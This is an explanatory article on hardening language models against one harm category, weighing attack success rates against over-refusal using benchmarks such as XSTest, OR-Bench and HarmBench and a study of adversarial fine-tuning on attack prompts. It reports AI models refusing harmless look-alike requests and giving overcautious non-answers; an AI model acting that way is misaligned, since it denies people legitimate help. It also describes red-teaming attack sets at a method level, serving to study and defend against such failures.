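# Hardening a language model against one category of harm: what it gains in safety and costs in refusals, helpfulness and variety of answers

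## What targeted safety hardening is, and the two errors it trades

Targeted hardening is training or filtering aimed at the kinds of harmful request that a language model handles badly. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained further to answer requests and decline some of them. They seldom decline harmful requests equally well in every subject, and a developer who finds a weakness has to fix it without making the model worse at handling other requests on related subjects.

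Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), the safety and capability report published with the model, compares Sonnet 5 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 responded harmlessly to 97.71% of single harmful requests, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic also tested it as a coding agent that writes and runs code itself, giving it 61 malicious requests ten times each, including requests for malware and covert monitoring software. It refused 76.60% of these attempts. The two tests differ in both setting and subject, so a developer would want to know whether the model is weak on cybercrime or weak whenever it acts as an agent.

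The two main remedies are training the model further on malicious coding requests until it declines more of them, and leaving the model unchanged but adding a separate classifier that blocks such requests. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests, and its failure rate on them was about two thirds lower than Sonnet 4.6's. But on 61 permitted security requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, Sonnet 5 helped only 91.55% of the time, roughly triple the failure rate of Sonnet 4.6, which helped 97.33% of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of any one remedy, because the two models differ in much besides their handling of malware.

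### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't by itself teach it to refuse any. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on everyday instructions with no added safety examples. They read its first 50 responses to a set of malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. They also trained versions on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, each pairing a malicious instruction with a safe response, usually a refusal. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these examples was enough to make the model's responses substantially less harmful.

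Commercial chat models go through a longer process, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes the one Meta used. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw an unsafe answer, then wrote the safe and helpful answer that the model ought to give. The researchers trained the model on these pairs, a method called supervised fine-tuning. After only a few thousand pairs they switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the model was already writing safe answers more detailed than the average annotator's. In this method, an annotator writes a risky prompt, reads several answers from the model and picks the safest. The researchers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers for safety, and then adjust the chat model to produce higher-scoring answers. Another reward model scores helpfulness, so the chat model is trained for both safety and helpfulness at once.

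The Llama 2 team trained six versions of its model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anything from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed flat, but the model refused more legitimate questions. Smaller experiments can set the balance with a single number. The training runs in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) use a coefficient between 0 and 1 to weight harmful examples against benign ones.

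### Harm categories and the two remedies

A harm category is a class of forbidden content or help, defined by a developer's policy or a benchmark. The Llama 2 team used three broad ones: criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice on medicine, money or law. The experiments in *Every Sample Counts* (2026) draw on BeaverTails, a dataset of 330,000 human-annotated prompts and responses with 14 categories, one of which combines violence with aiding and abetting. Because these lists differ, every error rate in this field is relative to a policy. For example, whether refusing to discuss a drug dose counts as a success or a mistake depends on which list the tester uses.

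Adversarial training is further training on prompts that people or programs have built to draw out harmful answers, paired with safe responses. Over 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, attacked successive versions of Llama 2, and the team used what they found in further training. Over several rounds on the smallest model, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. To use adversarial training for targeted hardening, developers choose attack prompts from the category where the model did worst.

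A guardrail classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it assigns to a forbidden category. Meta's Llama Guard is one, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports results for Meta's next generation of models with and without it. Adversarial training alters the weights that the model uses for every task, so training on malware requests may also change its answers about ordinary programming. A classifier leaves the model unchanged, and the developer can adjust or remove the classifier without retraining the model. Classifiers handle dual-use requests poorly, because the answers would serve a legitimate researcher and an attacker equally well. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its Transparency Hub that the broader safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 also limit biology research capabilities that people could use for good.

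### Counting the two errors

Either remedy can fail in two ways. The model may give a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get such an answer. The model may also refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign test prompts that the model refuses. The two rates have different denominators, as the invented counts below show.

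| | Model helps | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Benign prompts | 475 | 25 | 500 |

The attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%, and the over-refusal rate is 25/500, or 5%. Suppose the developer hardens the model, and it now helps with 6 of the harmful prompts and refuses 60 of the benign ones. The attack success rate drops to 3% and over-refusal rises to 12%. Total refusals rise from 195 to 254 out of 700, but that total doesn't show that 24 of the extra refusals stopped a harmful answer and 35 turned away a legitimate question.

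Test sets also contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than a public chat service is likely to receive. Suppose 100,000 real requests include 100 harmful ones and 2,000 benign ones as tricky as those in the test. At the rates above, hardening would prevent 12 harmful answers and cause 140 more mistaken refusals. Most people would accept that trade for biological weapons, but probably not for rude jokes.

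The table is simplified, because a model can respond to a harmful prompt without refusing or doing harm, for instance by explaining why a scheme is illegal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), one automatic judge scored models' answers for harm and another scored them for compliance. Compliance scores were generally higher, and on the smallest model the two scores often moved in opposite directions as training continued. To separate these cases, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. It defines the over-refusal rate as P(refusal | benign prompt) and the attack success rate as P(unsafe answer | toxic prompt). The paper's two judge models agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on which answers were unsafe, so small differences in attack success rates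 deserve some caution.

### Look-alike prompts and the early tests

Until 2023, safety tests consisted mostly of harmful prompts, on which a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. That July, the Llama 2 team also counted false refusals. The rate was about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but much higher on 210 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones in wording or form, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. A month later, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public test for false refusals, with 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by a few words, such as how to kill a person. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%, often by declining and then answering. After this and other criticism, its developers dropped the system prompt, the standing instructions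 that came before every conversation. In September, Bianchi and colleagues reported that a model they had trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 early XSTest questions. By 2024, Meta was adding harmless look-alikes of harmful prompts, with helpful answers, to Llama 3's safety training. The problem has since shrunk in some models and persisted in others. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended XSTest to 340 safe prompts and found full refusal rates from 1.2% for DeepSeek-R1 to 23.4% for Qwen2-VL.

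### Why the errors are linked

A guardrail classifier might give each prompt a danger score from 0 to 100 and block everything above a cut-off. Some harmful prompts look innocent and score low, and some harmless ones look alarming and score high, so any cut-off lets through some harmful prompts and blocks some harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 blocks more harmful prompts, but also the harmless ones that scored between 50 and 70. The pair of error rates the developer chooses is called the system's operating point.

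A chat model has no visible dial of this kind, but its system prompt can act like one. Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 and a model from the French company Mistral with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, and OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison. These are the shares of prompts that each fully refused:

| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% |
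| Mistral, safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14% |
| Llama 2, safety prompt | 99.5% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% |

In both pairs, the model's weights stay the same and only the instructions change, and both columns rise. The tradeoff varies widely. Mistral's model gained 64 points on unsafe prompts and about 9 points of over-refusal, while Llama 2 gained 2 points on unsafe prompts and 24 of over-refusal. The rows come from different models, so they don't trace a single curve, but overlapping scores would produce a similar pattern. The last few harmful prompts left to catch look most like ordinary questions, so a boundary strict enough to catch them also catches many ordinary questions.

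GPT-4 and Llama 2 without its system prompt refused the same share of unsafe prompts, but GPT-4 refused less than half as many safe ones. Moving the refusal boundary can't produce that difference. GPT-4 was better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, and a model that improves at this can lower both errors at once. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model than Sonnet 5, refused 90.25% of the malicious coding requests in Anthropic's June tests and helped with 99.64% of the permitted ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, refused 84.3% of the malicious requests, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor, and Anthropic reports that help with permitted requests rose from 88.7% to 98.9%.

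It is less clear what makes some models better at telling attacks from safe look-alikes. Meta's researchers found that larger Llama 3 models do this more reliably and so reach a better balance of the two errors. But size can't be the only factor, since the Llama 2 model in the table is ten times as large as Mistral's and refuses more safe questions.

Comparisons across many models conflict on how closely safety and over-refusal are linked. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) report a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones over 32 models, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas found practically none (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance over 21 open models. Part of the gap is probably due to how they measure safety, because Cui and colleagues count refusals and Al Hasan and Biswas also give credit for safe answers. The mix of models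 matters too. On OR-Bench's prompts, Al Hasan and Biswas measured 11.12% over-refusal and 0.30% harmful compliance for Llama-3-8B, and 0.26% and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which looks like a trade-off. But Qwen-2.5-7B was low on both (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B was high on both (40.70% and 11.70%), so a model that refuses often doesn't necessarily refuse the right prompts.

### What a refusal count leaves out

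A model can answer a question without refusing and still answer it poorly. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer their safe prompts as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant. Anthropic's testers found that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" (discouraging or moralizing) responses than Sonnet 4.6, and these may not count as refusals. Sonnet 5 also scored 72.4% on a set of reading questions, compared with 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6, almost entirely because it chose "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. That drop may have causes other than safety training, but over-refusal tests don't catch this kind of overcaution.

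General tests of helpfulness can miss unnecessary refusals. The LLaMA version trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of the look-alike questions, yet it did about as well as the version trained without safety examples on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to ordinary instructions. A developer who relied on AlpacaEval alone would have concluded that the safety training had not made the model less helpful.

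Response diversity is how much a model's answers, to one prompt or to many, differ in wording, content or viewpoint. XSTest reports that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals used the same short apology, whatever the subject, while the other models' refusals were often long and varied. Uniform refusals are at most a minor loss. It would matter more if hardening also narrowed the answers a model does give. Those could become much more repetitive without any change in the model's attack success rate or over-refusal rate.

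## Finding a weak harm category and measuring both errors in it

Anthropic's June tests left open whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 was weak on cybercrime or weak whenever it worked as an agent. A developer has to settle that kind of question before choosing a remedy, and the usual way takes four steps:

1. Choose a taxonomy (a list of harm categories with definitions) and sort the test prompts into it.
2. Send the model harmful prompts from every category and work out the attack success rate in each.
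3. Send it look-alike prompts from the same categories and work out the over-refusal rate in each.
4. Repeat the tests with new prompts, other judges and other random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements in training and in sampling answers.

A category is weak if its attack success rate stays above what the developer will accept even after the repeats. The refusal rate on the harmless look-alikes affects the choice of remedy. If a model answers many harmful requests on a subject and also refuses many harmless ones, it is bad at telling them apart, and training it simply to refuse more will make it refuse even more harmless requests.

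### Choosing the categories

Public test sets divide harm in different ways. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing platform that uses six sets of safety prompts, each with between 5 and 14 categories. SORRY-Bench divides 440 unsafe instructions into 44 categories. Narrow categories help to locate a weakness, but SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each, so one changed answer moves a category's score by ten percentage points.

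Harmful prompts and look-alikes also need to be sorted into the same categories, but sets from different sources often use different ones. Three of the four over-refusal sets in aiXamine have 2, 10 and 18 categories, and the fourth has none. One solution is to re-sort existing prompts into a single list of categories. Another is to make the look-alikes from the harmful prompts, as Cui and colleagues did for OR-Bench. They had an open model write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each one into five harmless versions. Three other models then voted on whether each version was harmless, which left about 80,000 prompts. A subset of around 1,000 hard prompts contains only those that at least three of the leading models refused.

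This method leaves some harmful prompts in the harmless set. Cui and colleagues checked the voting models against expert labels and estimated that, if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because selecting prompts that models refuse also favours harmful ones. These prompts hardly affect the result for a model that refuses half the subset, but Llama-3.1-70B refused only 3.0%, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

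### How far refusal varies between categories

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts, drawn from SORRY-Bench and a collection of real chatbot conversations and sorted into the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3. Overall, 77% of the responses did not comply. The rate was 95% for violent crimes and 92% for sex-related crimes, but only 47% for specialised advice, which covers medical, legal and financial questions.

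Specialised advice looks like the weak category, but part of the gap probably comes from policy. The Llama Guard definition counts any specialised medical, legal or financial advice as a violation, while many developers want their models to answer at least some of these questions. The sample is also small, because the researchers guaranteed only ten prompts per category. All 16 models answered the same prompts, so one oddly worded prompt can shift all their results together. Overall compliance ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, so a pooled figure can suggest which category to test but doesn't show that any particular model is weak in it.

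Over-refusal is just as uneven. These are some of the results from OR-Bench's hard subset, as the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused:

| | Sexual | Self-harm | Privacy | Hate | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 39.2 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.9 | 89.8 | 70.2 | 73.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 53.1 | 43.4 | 49.3 | 29.5 | 46.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 2.5 | 14.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 12.7 |
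| Mistral Large | 0.0 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |

Claude 3 Opus refused nearly everything except prompts on sexual topics, which were among the ones Qwen's model refused most. A developer can't assume that a category which causes trouble in one model will cause trouble in another. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and refusal rates have changed a lot since. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months after Claude 3 Opus, refused 43.8% overall. The rates are also higher than in ordinary use because of how Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts. For example, Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset and 73% of the full set.

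The order of the prompts can also skew a test's results. OR-Bench's hard file groups its prompts by category, and those at the top cover only deception and harassment. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) first used prompts from the top of the file to test whether vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, refuse borderline questions more often when a blank image is added. The researchers found a larger effect when they repeated the test with 30 prompts from each of the ten categories. The most affected category differed between models.

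Images can also set off refusals when the request itself is harmless. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) displayed 100 harmful instructions from each of 12 categories as text in images, along with a harmless version of each, and asked 18 models only to describe the images. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the images with harmful text and 0.6% of the harmless ones, whereas GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the images with harmful text and none of the harmless ones. Llama 4 Scout failed to answer 12.7% of the harmless ones, which the researchers attribute to trouble reading the text rather than to caution. Without the harmless versions as a control, some such failures would have looked like over-refusal.

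### Reading the two errors together

Attack success and over-refusal in the same category can point to different problems. Mistral's models answered more than half of OR-Bench's harmful prompts on sexual topics, and Mistral Large refused none of the harmless ones. A developer who wanted a stricter policy on sexual topics could make the model refuse more, with some room for extra refusals of harmless prompts. On self-harm, almost every model refused almost all the harmful prompts, but Llama-3-8B also refused 89.8% of the harmless ones, so more safety training on self-harm would do that model little good.

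Cui and colleagues calculated the 0.89 correlation between the two kinds of refusal from each model's overall rates. It suggests that most models differ mainly in how readily they refuse, and the changes between versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo fit that pattern. The March 2023 version refused 57.4% of the hard harmless prompts. Version 0125 refused only 12.7% of them, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. When the researchers gave it a system prompt asking it to be safe as well as helpful, it refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones. The same instruction made Mistral Large refuse about 20% more of the harmful prompts and only 10% more of the harmless ones. A developer therefore has to measure how many more harmless prompts the model in question refuses under a stricter boundary.

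### How little a small category can show

HarmBench is one of the most widely used sets of harmful prompts. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited the version in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, using results for 81 models. Of the 400 prompts in that version, 100 concern copyright, 67 cybercrime and 56 chemical or biological harm, but only 25 concern harassment and 22 general harm. The leaderboard's other three sets of harmful prompts are even less useful for finding weaknesses, because almost every model passes almost every item.

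Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 of the 25 harassment prompts. The attack success rate is 20%, but a different 25 prompts on the same subject might have given a different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, whose formula appears in *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals in biology. For k failures in n prompts, the limits are

(2k + z² ± z√(z² + 4k(1 − k/n))) / (2(n + z²)),

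where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With k = 5 and n = 25, the limits are about 9% and 39%. The model could be fairly good on harassment or very bad. The simpler textbook formula breaks down near zero: for no failures in 25 prompts it gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, whereas Wilson's runs from 0% to about 13%.

Now suppose that hardening halves the true rate from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with separate prompts before and after, a tester needs roughly

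n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

prompts in each run, so about 200. Side effects can take more. Detecting a rise in over-refusal from 5% to 10% needs about 430 look-alikes in each run, so a test set with equal numbers of attacks and look-alikes may be big enough to show the benefit and too small to show the cost. Rare failures are harder still. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out that all 400 HarmBench prompts together have an 18.7% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and that an 80% chance takes about 4,670 prompts per model.

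Using the same prompts before and after hardening usually helps, because the standard method for comparing the results, McNemar's test, counts only the prompts on which the model's behaviour changed. Even so, a very small category may have too few prompts to give a significant result. If hardening fixed all five harassment failures and caused no new ones, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold. To deal with this, *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, reports an interval but runs no test for individual subject areas, and labels anything with fewer than 25 pairs of prompts an insufficient sample.

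Picking the worst-scoring category out of many tends to overstate how weak it is. If a model has a true attack success rate of 10% in each of 14 categories and is tested on 25 prompts per category, the chance that at least one category scores 20% or higher is about 76%. A developer who hardened the model against that category and retested it would probably see an improvement even if the hardening did nothing, because the first score was high by chance. Retesting the category on new prompts before any training removes most of this effect.

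### Scores that mix several behaviours

Even a large category may measure more than one thing. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which models passed which HarmBench prompts. They fitted statistical models to part of the results and used them to predict the rest. Giving each language model three separate tendencies, one for direct requests, one for requests inside a longer passage of context and one for copyright, cut the average error (log-loss, where lower is better) to 0.258, from 0.322 for the best single-tendency model. Copyright differed most from the other two, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what the model memorised. Direct and contextual requests still behaved somewhat differently after the researchers removed the copyright prompts, but separating them improved predictions much less.

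This is relevant to the question about Sonnet 4.6. Most of HarmBench's subject categories contain both direct and contextual prompts, so a poor cybercrime score might be due to the subject or the form of the request. A developer can tell which by making the same requests in several forms, such as a plain question and a coding agent task, and by testing other harmful subjects in the agent setting. If the model fails on all subjects as an agent, training it on malware questions addresses only part of the problem.

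In HELM, two language models mark every answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave full marks. A looser rule would raise every model's pass rate, though not necessarily by the same amount in each category.

### Repeating the test

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how much safety scores vary for seemingly unimportant reasons. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of general instructions with safety-related content removed. They repeated every training run with five random seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested the saved models on SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts.

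All the models became more willing to fulfil harmful requests, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed raised the share of requests that a model fulfilled after four passes through the data from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 prompts out of 440. Scores also differed when the researchers tested a single trained model five times with some randomness in its answers, and they generally varied more after training than before. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

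Fraser and colleagues weren't training for safety, and their models were small, so the size of these swings may not carry over to hardening a large commercial model. But adversarial training is also fine-tuning, and a gain of a few points in a single before-and-after comparison could just be a lucky seed. Training several versions with different seeds gives an estimate of the noise, but takes several times the compute. Sampling several answers per prompt takes less compute and shows how often the model fails on each prompt, which is useful later for choosing training data.

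### What the judge counts as a refusal

Automatic judges define refusal in different ways, and the simplest method looks for set phrases. Cui and colleagues used phrase matching on the full OR-Bench set because it was fast and cheap, and on samples its results for two models were within 1.2% to 2.4% of GPT-4's judgements. Phrase matching is probably less accurate now, because Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and models from early 2026 in 0–4%. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) still counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of ten phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". One of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals in Li and colleagues' study begins "I'm not going to help with this", which matches none of the ten. A helpful answer that includes "I can't guarantee" would count as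 a refusal.

Judges that read the whole response have to decide how to classify those that fall between refusal and compliance. Li and colleagues ignored what a model claimed to be doing and asked whether it delivered what the user had requested fully, in recognisable part or not at all. Only 4% of the responses were partial, but 39% of the non-compliant ones still offered substantive help of a safer kind, such as information or resources. OR-Bench counts such responses as indirect refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas told their judges to count evasive answers as refusals but to treat a response that safely corrects a harmful premise as compliance. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports one analysis that divides responses into refusals and everything else, and another that sorts them into six types, which keeps requests for clarification separate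 from safe help.

The definition of refusal can change a result greatly. Under OR-Bench's definition, GPT-5 Nano refused 14.5% of DUAL-Bench's images with harmful text. For 12.9% of the images, though, it described the image and also warned about the text, which Ren and colleagues consider the ideal response. They subtract these cases, which leaves an over-refusal rate of 1.6%. The same correction lowers GPT-4.1's rate only from 70.4% to 70.2%.

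Judging whether an answer is harmful is harder. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on audio-language models, compares an automatic judge with human annotators on 500 responses. They agreed on 90.8%, but the judge called 43 safe responses unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones, so it put the unsafe share at 45.2%, compared with the annotators' 37.2%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results on 6,442 human-checked responses from tests with deliberate attacks. Automatic judges did only slightly better than chance on average and overstated how often the attacks worked. Together, the two papers suggest that a judge that does well on plain harmful prompts may do badly on adversarial ones, since attacks often produce garbled or unusual text that the judges weren't built to read.

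Judges' errors also vary by category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Specialised advice, the category with the least refusal in Li and colleagues' study, is therefore also one where a single judge's verdict on harm is not very reliable. (Their own judge had only to decide whether the model complied, which is easier, and it matched the human labels in 95 of 100 cases.) *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that the judges it compares are only moderately correlated, and gives its results under several of them. If a category looks weak under one judge and average under another, the developer should have people read a sample of the answers before trying to fix it.

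### What to measure before hardening

The developer should do all of this before hardening the model, because a developer who chooses the tests afterwards may unintentionally choose ones that make the result look better. The judge, its definition of refusal, the system prompt, the temperature and the number of seeds should be the same in the runs before and after hardening. The developer should also write down in advance how much extra over-refusal is acceptable for a given gain in safety.

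| Measurement | What to run | What it would reveal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success in the target category | About 200 harmful prompts or more, in several forms | Whether the remedy works |
| Over-refusal in the target category | Several hundred look-alikes from the same category | Refusals of legitimate requests on the same subject |
| Both errors in every other category | The same kinds of prompts, category by category | Harm or caution that has spread or shifted elsewhere |
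| Refusals of ordinary benign prompts | A sample of everyday requests with no link to any harm | A model that has become cautious in general |
| Capability | General benchmarks, plus permitted work close to the target, such as website security testing | Lost skill, or worse answers that are not refusals |
| Response diversity | Several answers to each of a set of open-ended harmless prompts, compared for wording, content and viewpoint | Answers that have become more alike |

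The training data must exclude the harmful prompts and look-alikes in this baseline, along with close paraphrases of them. Otherwise a better score may show only that the model has learned those particular prompts.

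## Training the model on attack prompts from its weak spots

Once baseline tests have found a weakness, the most direct remedy is adversarial training on prompts that the model fails. The developer has to choose how much harmless material to add and which failures to include, since a model may fail on one prompt nearly every time and on another once in fifty tries. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested both choices in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, using two open models from Meta, Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

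They picked training prompts by how often the model failed on them, regardless of harm category. A developer could run the same procedure on prompts from a single category, such as cybercrime, but the experiment's results don't show how well that would work.

### Scoring prompts by how often the model fails

Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of attack prompts, and had the model answer each one 64 times with some randomness in its answers. Three guardrail classifiers labelled every answer as harmful or unharmful, and the majority decided. The harmful rate of a prompt p is

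hr(p) = (answers to p that at least two judges labelled harmful) / 64.

If six of the 64 answers are harmful, hr(p) is about 0.09. The procedure takes 320,000 answers and 960,000 judgements per model, but sampling fewer answers per prompt would miss many failures. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of producing none in ten tries and about a 4% chance of producing none in 64.

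The researchers kept only the prompts with 0 < hr(p) < 1, meaning those that drew harmful answers some of the time but not always, and called them the eligible pool. Prompts with a rate of 0 give no failure to correct, and prompts with a rate of 1 give none of the model's own safe answers, which the method uses as training answers. For Llama-3-8B, 2,607 of the 5,000 prompts never drew a harmful answer, 5 always did, and the other 2,388 formed the pool. Most of these aren't very hard, since only 436 drew harmful answers at least 40% of the time and 741 did so less than 5% of the time.

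For each eligible prompt, Gupta and colleagues picked one of the model's safe answers at random. Nobody has to write answers, and the training text stays close to the model's usual style. However, the method relies heavily on the judges, because the same three classifiers label the training answers and score the finished model. If two of them miss a harmful answer, it could enter the training data, and similar answers would then go uncounted in the tests. This is a real concern because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found automatic judges barely better than chance on responses to deliberate attacks.

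### The five training sets

| Set | Attack prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The hardest half of the pool | None |
| Random | A random half of the pool | None |
| Control | None | As many ordinary requests |
| Hard-Mixed | The hardest half of the pool | As many look-alikes |
| Random-Mixed | A random half of the pool | As many look-alikes |

The researchers stopped at half of the pool, which is 1,194 prompts for Llama-3-8B, because the easier half almost never draws harmful answers. They acknowledge that choosing this cut-off after looking at the distribution of rates of harmful answers is a weakness.

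The mixed sets alternate attack prompts with contrast data, which pairs harmless requests written in the style of attacks with helpful answers. These look-alike prompts also come from WildJailbreak. To get the helpful answers, the researchers sampled four answers to each prompt and kept the prompt if the model complied at least once. About 91% passed. Llama-3-8B refused the look-alikes 17.5% of the time, so if its refusals had been random, it would have refused all four times on only about one prompt in a thousand. The 9% that failed must therefore be mostly prompts that the model refuses consistently, which means the contrast data leaves out the look-alikes it handles worst.

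All five runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each run made one pass through its data with one random seed.

### What the training did to both errors

These are the results for Llama-3-8B on prompts that the training data didn't include:

| Training | Attack success rate | Look-alikes refused | Plain benign prompts refused |
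|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hard prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hard prompts mixed 1:1 with contrast data | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Training on hard prompts alone prevented about four fifths of the harmful answers, but the model then refused most harmless look-alikes and almost a third of plain requests. Adding contrast data removed more than half of the extra refusals on both kinds of prompt, but also lost about a third of the safety gain. The model trained on the mixed set still refused look-alikes more than twice as often as the untrained one.

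The mixed sets let more harmful answers through than the sets with attack prompts only, so Gupta and colleagues overstate the case when they call the mixed sets strictly better trade-offs. A developer guarding against help with biological weapons might reasonably prefer the attack-only sets, for their lower 2.1% rate of harmful answers.

The safety gain also depends on the test. On attack prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix, the untrained model had an attack success rate of 3.2%. Training on hard prompts alone cut this to 0.3%, but training on the mixed set cut it only to 2.9%. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, both kinds of training cut the rate from 1.1% to 0.1%.

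The smaller model's gain in safety came with a larger rise in refusals of harmless look-alike prompts. Training on hard prompts cut its attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 20.1% to 1.1% but raised its refusals of look-alikes from 14.3% to 90.0%. Training on the mixed set gave an attack success rate of 3.4% and a refusal rate of 66.2%. This fits Meta's finding that its larger Llama 3 models are better at telling harmful prompts from look-alikes, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

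### What the control run rules out

Any further training might make a model more cautious, even on data unrelated to safety. The control run tests for this by training the model on the same number of ordinary requests, paired with the model's own answers. Afterwards Llama-3-8B refused 32.4% of the look-alikes, up from 22.4%, and 4.7% of plain requests, up from 4.5%. So fine-tuning in general could account for about 10 of the 61 points that hard prompts added to refusals of look-alikes, and for almost none of the rise on plain requests, while the rest comes from the attack data.

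The hard set differs from the control set in the style of its prompts and in its answers, many of which are presumably refusals, so comparing the two sets doesn't reveal which difference is responsible. A control set of ordinary-looking prompts paired with refusals would have helped to separate the two effects.

The control run also raised the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 1.1% to 6.8%, which agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding that ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training. A developer who adds a lot of harmless data to limit refusals should therefore check that the model still refuses blatant requests.

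### Hardest prompts or random ones

The researchers expected that the hardest half of the pool would be worth more than a random half. Without contrast data it made little difference. On WildJailbreak, Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 2.1% after training on the hardest half and 3.1% after training on the random one, and for the 3B model the order was reversed (1.1% and 0.9%). Differences appeared once they added contrast data:

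| Mixed set | Attack success rate | Look-alikes refused | Plain benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, random half | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, random half | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

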